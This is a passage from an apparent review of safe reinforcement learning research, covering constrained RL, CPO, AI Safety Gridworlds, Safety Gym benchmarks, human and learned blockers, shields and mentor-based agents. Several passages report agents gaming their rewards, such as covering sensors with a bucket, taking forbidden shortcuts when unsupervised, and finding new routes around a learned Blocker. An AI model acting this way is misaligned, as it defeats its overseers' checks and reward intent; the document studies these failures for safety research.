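Statisticians and econometricians had worked on distribution shift long before 2016, and the paper mostly reviews their work. One approach assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input does not. Suppose noisy recordings make up 5% of a speech recogniser's training data but 50% of what it hears in use. Training can then count each noisy recording ten times (0.50/0.05) and each clean one about half a time (0.50/0.95). This correction becomes unreliable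 when the training data differ greatly from the data in use, because a few recordings then dominate the result. It also can't help with a kind of noise that never occurred in training. Nobody can check the covariate shift assumption without correct answers for the new data, so the system may fail without warning.

Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech system on standard recordings so that it would report its confidence accurately on noisy and accented speech. Amodei had already helped to build a speech recogniser in 2015, which the paper cites as evidence that training on many kinds of data helps with new kinds. So in this case, the shared-author part of the test identifies earlier work that the paper drew on.

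The problem also appeared in research that grew out of scalable oversight. A reward model learns from a language model's early replies, then has to score the different replies that the language model gives after training. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as distributional shift. Collecting new comparisons during training helped with summaries of online posts, where people preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's output. It made little difference on the simpler style tasks.

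Counts of recent papers don't show how much research on distribution shift there is now. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together grew from 18% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, but this category includes much besides distribution shift, and the increase coincided with the field's move to large language models.

| Problem | Earlier work | Direct descendants | Present use |
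|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Constrained decision processes (1999), reversible exploration (2012), surveys (2014, 2015) | AI Safety Gridworlds, Safety Gym | RL and robotics research; for language-model agents, mainly tests and run-time guards |
| Scalable oversight | Learning from preferences (2012–2014), Christiano's essays (from 2015) | Christiano and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues | Training of chat models; research on supervising more capable systems |
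| Side effects | Reachability in safe exploration | Krakovna and colleagues; at one remove, Turner and colleagues | Small environments; an AUP-style penalty on finished agents |
| Reward hacking | Evolved circuits, glitches in games | The frozen reward model in Pong | A practical problem in training and testing frontier models |
| Distribution shift | Statistics, econometrics, speech recognition | No clear line | A large field, mostly independent of the paper |

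## Can an agent learn under a limit on harm?

Constrained RL scores an agent twice. For a policy π, let J_R(π) be the total reward it can expect to earn and J_C(π) the total cost, or harm, it can expect to cause. Altman's problem from 1999 then becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where the designer chooses the limit d. Most of the experiments below use a cost of 1 for every step on which the agent does something unsafe and 0 for every other step. J_C is then the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode, meaning one run from a starting position to the next reset.

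The limit applies to the average across episodes. Suppose d is 25 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode meets the limit, and so does one that is safe for 39 episodes and unsafe at every step of the fortieth. Ray and colleagues mention stricter limits, such as a cap on the probability of an episode with very many unsafe steps or a separate limit for each state, but used the average in their experiments.

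### Putting a price on harm

Standard RL algorithms maximise a single number and have no direct way to respect a limit. The usual solution is to combine reward and cost into one expression, called a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. Maximizing L gives the same answer as the original problem if an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, J_C − d is zero or negative, so raising λ can't reduce L. The opponent's best choice is then λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that keep to the limit.

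Training alternates between the two sides. The agent acts for a while, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C. Then it adjusts λ. When λ goes up by one, L goes down by J_C − d, so the way to reduce L is to move λ in the direction of J_C − d:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

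Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start λ at 0.001 and set η to 0.035, with a limit of 25 and 20,000 steps of experience between updates, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. Suppose that a robot in this set-up takes a shortcut through a danger zone and spends 60 steps of each episode inside it. The first update gives

0.001 + 0.035 × (60 − 25) = 1.226.

Suppose each step in the zone earns the robot 4 extra points because the route is shorter. With a penalty of 1.226 points per step, the robot still gains by taking the shortcut. If it keeps doing so, the next three updates raise the penalty to 2.451, 3.676 and 4.901. Training starts to discourage the shortcut only after the third of these updates, when the penalty exceeds 4. By then the robot has completed 80 episodes and spent 4,800 steps in the zone, although the limit allowed 2,000.

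A neural network also changes its behaviour gradually, so λ keeps rising while the cost comes down and can go much too high. Suppose λ has reached 10 by the time the robot has become cautious and averages 10 unsafe steps per episode. Each update now lowers λ by only 0.035 × 15 = 0.525, so λ takes 12 updates to fall back below 4. During that time the robot avoids risks that the limit would allow, and afterwards it may return to the shortcut. Belouadah and colleagues describe this delay, and the resulting swings in cost, as a well-known weakness of the method.

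Starting with a high penalty on harm helps only partly. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues tried a starting penalty of 1,000 on their simplest robot, which kept to the limit but could lose a lot of reward. They also argued that a high starting penalty can't protect an agent throughout training, because the penalty falls once the agent is behaving safely, and the agent may then learn something new. In one of their tests, a four-legged robot with the usual low starting penalty more or less kept to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its measured harm then rose sharply, because the penalty had been high enough only while the robot was slow.

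### What Constrained Policy Optimization adds

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not only the final one. They cited the 2016 paper and the Mars rover study to explain why safe exploration matters. Pieter Abbeel worked on both the rover study and Achiam's paper.

Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost, using the experience that the current policy has just produced. It then looks for the change with the best predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

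- current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d
- difference between the new and old policies ≤ δ.

CPO needs the second condition because its predictions are reliable only for policies that behave much like the current one. It measures the difference between policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It also calculates a new λ from these conditions at every update, so λ does not have to build up gradually. If the robot were in the danger zone, CPO would try to reduce the harm at the first update. When no permitted change would bring the harm under the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces harm the most.

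Because the predictions can be wrong, the new policy may still break the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved that, as long as the conditions can be met, its cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

The discount γ makes later costs count for less, and ε is the most that the new policy's choices could raise expected future cost over the old policy's in any state. In their tests of CPO, Belouadah and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and δ to 0.01, which makes the added term about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows a cost of 140 above the limit. An agent that was unsafe at every step would have a discounted cost of only 100, so in this case the bound doesn't exclude any policy.

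The better evidence for CPO comes from experiments. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle while limiting the time they spent outside a narrower safe area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the measured harm close to the limit in all of these tasks. The ordinary multiplier method usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it during training. In most tasks, the researchers gave CPO a margin for error by adding to the measured harm the predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

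They also tested a fixed penalty. In the circle task with the four-legged robot, agents given a penalty of 1 per unit of cost accumulated huge costs, while agents given a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Searching between those values by trial and error would itself have been unsafe.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

Later in 2017, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published eight grid worlds for testing safety, each at most ten squares by ten. The agent can move in four directions. In several worlds it gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

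In every world, the agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. The two differ in four worlds, which Leike and colleagues call specification problems. These cover interrupting an agent, side effects, absent supervisors and reward hacking. In one of these worlds, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. In the other four worlds, the two scores are the same, but scoring well is difficult. These robustness problems cover self-modification, distribution shift, friendly and hostile surroundings, and safe exploration.

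Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems may deserve more attention, because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Exploring safely also earns an agent more reward in the long run, but it may have to go through many accidents before the reward corrects its behaviour.

In the Island Navigation task, the agent is a robot that must cross an island to reach a goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the agent receives its distance to the nearest water. The limit on harm is that it is supposed to keep this distance above zero from the start of training.

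Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learns from what its current policy does. Rainbow, an improved version of the network DeepMind had used to play Atari games, also learns from stored experience. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm had a way to use its distance from the water as a constraint. Rainbow also started with entirely random moves and reduced them to 1% over 900,000 steps, so it was bound to fall in early on. A programmer could have prevented every fall by blocking any move that would bring the distance to zero, but this requires knowing where each move leads.

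On the specification problems, both agents mostly earned high rewards but scored badly on the hidden measure. For example, they used the bucket and took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither algorithm was designed to prevent it.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. It has 18 tasks for safe exploration and nine similar tasks without dangers, for checking whether an agent can do the job at all. According to Ray and colleagues, earlier papers had used different environments and scored agents differently, which made their methods hard to compare.

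The three simulated robots are Point, which turns and moves forwards or backwards, Car, which has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Each task includes some of the following: danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Harder tasks contain more of them. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

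On every step the program reports 1 if the robot has done anything unsafe and 0 if not. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps per task and the Doggo robot for 100 million.

They compared five algorithms. Two were PPO and TRPO, ordinary RL algorithms that ignore cost. John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had developed both with colleagues. Two more were the same algorithms with a multiplier λ, and the fifth was CPO. The table gives their averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1 on each measure.

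| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with λ | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with λ | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods came close to the limit by the end of training but gave up most of the reward. CPO did worse on safety, contrary to what Achiam and colleagues had found two years earlier. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, attributed this to errors in CPO's approximations on these harder tasks. They also left out the component that predicts when the agent is about to enter an unsafe state, so they did not test the complete 2017 system.

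Doggo's results were the worst. PPO learned to walk and do the tasks when it could ignore the safety limit, but with λ added it earned an average reward of zero. TRPO with λ earned 5% of the reward that PPO earned without it. An agent that never learns to move around can easily keep to a safety limit, so keeping to it shows little unless the agent also earns reward.

### A safe final policy and safe learning

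The last column of the table measures safety over the whole of training, which the final policy can't show. Two robots could each train for 10,000 episodes and end up with 20 unsafe steps per episode. If one averaged 20 throughout, and the other averaged 200 for its first 1,000 episodes and 20 after that, their final policies would be equally safe. But the first robot would have taken 200,000 unsafe steps in total, and the second 380,000.

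Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost per step over the whole of training, which they call the cost rate. It is 0.020 for the first robot and 0.038 for the second. The limit of 25 in every 1,000 steps is equivalent to a cost rate of 0.025, so the second robot exceeded it.

They acknowledge that a long run can hide early harm. If the second robot trained for 100,000 episodes instead of 10,000, its cost rate would fall to about 0.022 and it would pass, even though it would have done all the same harm and more. The cost rate is also the same for a steady agent and one whose cost swings widely around the same average.

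A robot can stay within the limit and still take many unsafe steps. A cost rate of 0.025 allows 250,000 of them over 10 million steps, and 2.5 million over Doggo's 100 million. These numbers might be acceptable if each unsafe step means that a wheel crossed a painted line, but not if it means that the robot hit someone. Setting d to zero would remove the allowance on paper, but an algorithm that learns about a danger only by taking unsafe steps would still break the limit at first.

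### Safety-Gymnasium and recent results

*GUARD* (2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name, built on Safety Gym's code. Safety Gym's better-known successor, Safety-Gymnasium, appeared the same year. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety-Gymnasium as keeping the original aim of testing whether agents can learn a task without being unsafe during training, while adding more varied tasks and better simulation. Safety-Gymnasium and the limit of 25 are both still in use.

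Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine of its tasks. Five of these reward a simulated body, such as a humanoid or an ant, for moving forwards and count going too fast towards the limit. The other four are navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym. Their own method, CSPO, adds an immediate correction to λ whenever the agent breaks the limit. The correction grows with the size of the violation but is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on the quantity being limited, to make overshooting less likely.

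Averaged over the last 100 rounds of training, CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO with λ exceeded it on four, twice by less than one unit. IPO, which penalises an agent more steeply as it approaches the limit, exceeded it on eight. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had also found that IPO earned good rewards without reaching a policy within the limit. CSPO's developers ran the comparison and chose one of its settings separately for the two kinds of task, which may have favoured it.

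CSPO also still learns by breaking the limit. When the Point robot went over the limit while reaching a series of goals, CSPO took an average of about three rounds of 20,000 steps, or about 62,000 steps, to bring it back under, compared with seven rounds for PPO with λ. Belouadah and colleagues counted 66 violations for CSPO on this task and 112 for PPO with λ. Their measure of how often agents break the limit starts only after the first 30% of training, which is an odd choice for a study of safe exploration because an agent that has learned little is likely to do much of its harm before then.

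Other recent work also judges algorithms mainly by their final policy. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a faster benchmark, ranks algorithms by their final reward and whether their final cost is below 25, and reports violations during training in an appendix. *SB-TRPO* (2025) targets hard constraints, which an agent should never break, but requires a safety probability of only 50% for a result to be highlighted.

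Some methods do better during training. *ProSh* (2025) compared its method with five others on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reports that in most cases only one of the five, PPO-Saute, was safe while learning. PPO-Saute tells the agent how much more harm its limit allows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that filters, which replace dangerous actions before they take effect, can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training with no loss of performance compared with standard constrained methods. But a filter has to identify dangerous actions before the agent tries them.

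### How much of the 2016 request did the suites meet?

The gridworlds and Safety Gym gave researchers shared tasks and a number to improve, which is much of what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for in 2016. Changing the layout in every episode also fits the paper's request for dangers that an agent can learn to recognise in new places.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for agents that can predict catastrophes, but benchmark suites such as Safety Gym mostly test whether agents can learn from them. A Safety Gym robot has separate sensors for each kind of object, so it can tell a danger zone from a goal. When training starts, though, it doesn't know which is bad and which is good, and it finds out by driving into both. The suite gives it no safer way to learn this, comparable to the paper's example of buying a book about tigers instead of a tiger.

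Failure in Safety Gym is also mild. Its danger zones are circles on the ground with no physical effect, and when a robot enters one, the violation is counted and the robot drives on. In Island Navigation the robot breaks, but the next episode starts with a new one. Neither suite includes a mistake that permanently ends the agent's learning, as a helicopter crash might. The dangers in Safety Gym are also almost all physical, and pressing a wrong button is about as close as it gets to the "abstract catastrophes" in the 2016 proposal.

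Ray and colleagues also did not test the single architecture proposed in 2016. They used the same algorithms for every task but trained a new agent from scratch each time. However, they proposed an experiment closer to the 2016 idea, in which an agent learns to be safe in one task and then has to stay safe while it learns another.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that standard methods that learn directly from the results of their actions, without storing past experience, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They thought that agents that store past experience, or that have a model to predict what their actions will do, were more promising.

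### Can safety learned in a simulator transfer?

Defenders of this research can reply that none of these failures hurt anyone. A robot can enter a simulated danger zone 250,000 times, and its owner can then install only the finished policy on a real machine. On this view, only the finished policy needs to be safe, both in the simulator and outside it.

Robotics gives this reply some support. In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy for a robot hand entirely in simulation, varying friction, weight and other physical properties, and the policy could then turn a block in a real hand. This shows that a difficult skill can transfer from simulation to a real robot, though the policy had no limit on harm. Vignola and colleagues did test safe RL on real robots. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis, presents safe-control-gym, a robotics benchmark that is meant to help researchers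 evaluate safe learning with real robots in mind.

One of the gridworlds shows how transfer can fail. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one square. The agents' average scores were −78.5 and −72.5, whereas a quick crossing would have scored above zero. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. These agents had trained on only one layout, unlike the robot hand, which had practised under many conditions. Varying the layout, as Safety Gym does, should help, but a real robot can also differ from its simulated version in weight, grip and sensor accuracy.

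In constrained RL, if taking more risk earns more reward, training pushes the policy right up to the limit. In Belouadah and colleagues' test with the ant, CSPO's final cost was 24.5 against a limit of 25. If the same policy's cost were just 5% higher on a real machine, it would be 25.7, above the limit. A designer can leave a margin by training with a lower limit, such as 15, but the policy will then earn less reward. To choose the margin, the designer needs some idea of how wrong the simulator is, and finding that out may require tests on the real machine.

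The reply also makes safe learning much less important. If all the learning happens in a simulator, the cost rate doesn't matter, and a reckless learner that ends up with a safe policy is as good as a careful one. The cost rate does matter for an agent that keeps learning outside the simulator, for instance among people, whose behaviour Ray and colleagues expected to be hard to simulate. Transferring a safe policy gives such an agent a safer start, but its next experiment could still cause harm.

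## Can a supervisor or a fallback policy prevent mistakes during learning?

A constrained agent learns from harm it has already done. The alternative is to check each action before it takes effect and replace it if it looks dangerous. In 2017, research groups tried this using a human supervisor, formal rules, or a second learned policy. The supervisor and the formal rules prevented every accident in some tests. But all of these methods depend on something the agent didn't learn for itself, and later theoretical work suggests that an agent in a dangerous enough environment needs such help.

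### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues put a person between an RL agent and an Atari game. At each step, the person saw the current frame and the agent's proposed action. Safe actions went through. If an action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, on these decisions to predict when the person would step in. After 4.5 hours, the Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers had slowed the game down for the person, but now ran it at full speed.

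Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues picked outcomes to forbid. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the supervisor only had to recognise immediate danger. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

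Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that weren't used to train it, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Comparison agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked, never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Even after mastering the game, their supervised agent attempted a forbidden move about once in 80 episodes, which the Blocker had to stop. The attempts ended only when the researchers froze the network and made it always choose its top-rated action. A Blocker therefore has to stay in place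 for as long as the agent keeps learning.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by struggling through the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably contained nothing like this. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a fiftyfold improvement on the 0.005 for an agent without supervision, but it still means about 100 deaths in every million frames.

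### How much watching would it take?

Saunders and colleagues estimated the supervisor's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each of those examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

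The figure was this low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the zone this well would have taken 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes more human time to supervise by this method, because the person waits longer for something to block. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching. They concluded that the scheme would not scale to more complex environments as it stood. They suggested, among other things, calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar place.

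Robotics researchers still use human intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing systems generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent, which trains alongside the robot's policy and learns when to take over, what to do, and when to give control back. A person can still take over as a last resort, which seems necessary because an intervention agent that is still learning can't be reliable from the start.

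### Shields built from a model

The Blocker learned what was dangerous from examples, so it could miss a danger that looked different from all of them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead calculated in advance which actions a "shield" should forbid. The shield needs a safety specification and an abstraction before training starts. The specification is a list of rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this must always hold" or "if this happens now, that must happen next". The abstraction is a simplified model of everything the environment might do in response to each action.

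An algorithm computes the shield by treating the agent's interaction with its environment as a game that the agent loses if it breaks a rule. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rules whatever the environment does. During training, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, so opening it could add 6 litres before it can be closed again. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, because the level can reach at most 99, but not at 94, because it could reach 100. The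 shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it could drain 3. The agent is otherwise free to act, and learns through exploration which water levels need the least energy for heating.

Because the shield plans ahead, it can deal with dangers that a supervisor watching for immediate trouble would notice too late. For instance, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

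Alshiekh and colleagues tried one shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and another that lets the agent choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. With the second kind, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe action, so the shield has to stay on after training. In a simple driving simulation, unshielded agents were still crashing at the end of training, while shielded agents never crashed and learned faster. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all the tests. Each shield for the driving task, the water tank and two small grid worlds took two seconds or less to build.

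The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the pipe in the example could deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the level to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield was working as designed. The shield also needs information about the current state of the world. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's emulator. A robot's shield would have to infer the robot's state and surroundings from sensors. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe, and argue that this is unavoidable.

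Later work has relaxed some of the original conditions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites shielding methods for agents that see only part of their surroundings, for groups of agents, and for settings where the shield works with probabilities. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) continues this work and cites research on shields for systems whose inner workings are unknown.

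### A second policy that learns to undo

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used neither a list of dangers nor a model. Its agent learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which then tries to return everything to the starting position. The reset policy also learns to estimate how likely it is to succeed from any given state, and it uses this estimate to check each action the forward policy proposes. If the chance of getting back looks too low, it blocks the action and takes over. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more states, so the forward policy can explore further.

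This resembles the trusted fallback policy that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016, but here the fallback is still learning. Because estimates can be poor in unfamiliar states, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of networks, usually 20, and in most experiments stopped an action if any of them rated it too low.

The measure of success was the number of hard resets, the occasions when a person would have to rescue the robot. In a small grid world, letting the agent go ahead only if it had an estimated chance of at least 40% of getting back cut hard resets by 78%, compared with letting it go ahead regardless. The time needed to solve the task increased little or not at all. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many hard resets as an ordinary agent to reach the same final reward, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated running robot on a clifftop needed about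 a tenth as many as an ordinary agent and ended up with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

The designer still has to tell the agent how to recognise the starting position, and the agent has to be able to undo the task. How the designer defines the starting position also affects what the method protects. The running robot's reset policy earned reward for standing upright near where it began, so the robot could break a vase on the way and still count as fully reset.

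The reset policy can't prevent first accidents either. Eysenbach and colleagues write that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed a rescue. They also counted every rescue as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. All their experiments were in simulation, where rescues take no human effort.

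### Why trying everything leads to ruin

The supervisor, the formal model and the description of a starting position are all forms of outside knowledge. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter consider an agent that has none. It picks actions, sees the results, and is never reset. It also can't rule out any environment that a computer could simulate.

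Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets this requirement, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. The paper calls this assumption "No Heaven". Without it, an agent might find such a course and have no reason to explore further.

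Suppose a robot keeps passing a red button, and each press has a 1% chance of destroying it. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose the robot survives ten presses and never presses the button again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that the eleventh press brings maximal reward forever.
3. The robot never makes an eleventh press, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
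4. In the second world, the robot passes up a perfect future every time it walks past the button, so its expected reward never approaches the best possible. A computer could simulate this world, so an asymptotically optimal robot would have to do well in it.
5. An asymptotically optimal robot therefore can't stop after ten presses. The same reasoning applies to any other number, so it has to keep pressing the button forever.
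6. Its chance of surviving 500 presses is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, and the chance falls towards zero as the presses continue.

The same argument covers any plan a computer could carry out, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up, so every disaster that stays within the agent's reach will eventually happen. The paper proves a similar result for agents that only have to be close to optimal on average.

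The alternative to destruction is that the disaster becomes permanently impossible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent in this position incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself. The word fits less well if the robot's owner removes the button. Cohen, Catt and Hutter make a similar point about parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

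A designer could also build in the knowledge that red buttons don't bring perfect happiness on the eleventh press. The robot could then stop pressing, but its guarantee would no longer cover every computable world.

### Giving up on the best policy

One reply is to accept that the agent may never find the best policy. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, but that meant he could never be sure what he was missing.

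An agent that weighs the likely benefits of exploring may make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 after that. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. Trying it at the start raises the agent's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still fails at step 100, trying it again would lower expected reward to at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop. But weighing the benefits doesn't make the agent safe, because it would press the red button if it started out too optimistic about it.

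Cohen, Catt and Hutter's own proposal is an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust, and doesn't have to be very good at the task. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it does whatever it currently believes is best. The paper proves that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

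They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a one-in-five chance of holding an inescapable trap. The mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

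Mentee's guarantee covers its reward and its use of the mentor, but not its overall safety, because it may enter a trap while doing what it wrongly believes is best. However, a mentor needs less insight than the supervisor in *Trial without Error*, who had to recognise a catastrophe before it happened. For example, a pilot may never perform some complicated and fatal sequence of manoeuvres, yet fail to see the danger when an agent begins one.

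### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) added a guarantee about safety itself. Its agent keeps a set of possible world models and updates the probability of each as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. The agent tends to let the mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, and always does so if every policy has a worst case of zero.

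Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and stops needing it. If β is high enough, the agent will also probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it.

The proof uses an imaginary world like the one with the eleventh press, but with the reward reversed. This world is identical to the real one until some unprecedented event occurs, after which reward is zero forever. The agent has no evidence against this world, because the event has never happened. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps this world among the models it considers, so the worst case for causing the event is zero reward. The agent therefore picks another action or defers to the mentor.

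The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true model at the start, and c is the probability of the disastrous version relative to the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, then cw is 0.001. A β of 0.95 gives a negative number here, which is no guarantee at all. To get a 99% guarantee, the designer would have to set β to 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise w and make this easier.

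The guarantee covers a kind of event only until it first happens, so it doesn't cover a type of crash that the mentor has already caused. The agent is also wary of new events that would be harmless or useful. The larger obstacle is computation, because Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that nobody could run except with very simple sets of models. They hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

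### Asking for help when unsure

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent does not reason over whole models of the world. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Small risks at each step therefore accumulate, as they do for the agent beside the ledge.

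The agent never sees these probabilities and never restarts after a disaster. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with two earlier results in constrained RL, which guarantee that an agent will respect limits it doesn't know in advance. Those results assume that the agent already has a safe policy, observes the harm it does, and periodically returns to a starting state.

Plaut and colleagues instead assume "local generalization", which means that if two situations are similar, what the mentor did in one is nearly as safe in the other. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed number L. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.002. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, an agent that takes this loss at each of 1,000 steps could have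 only a 14% chance of avoiding one, so it can't just copy the nearest example.

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

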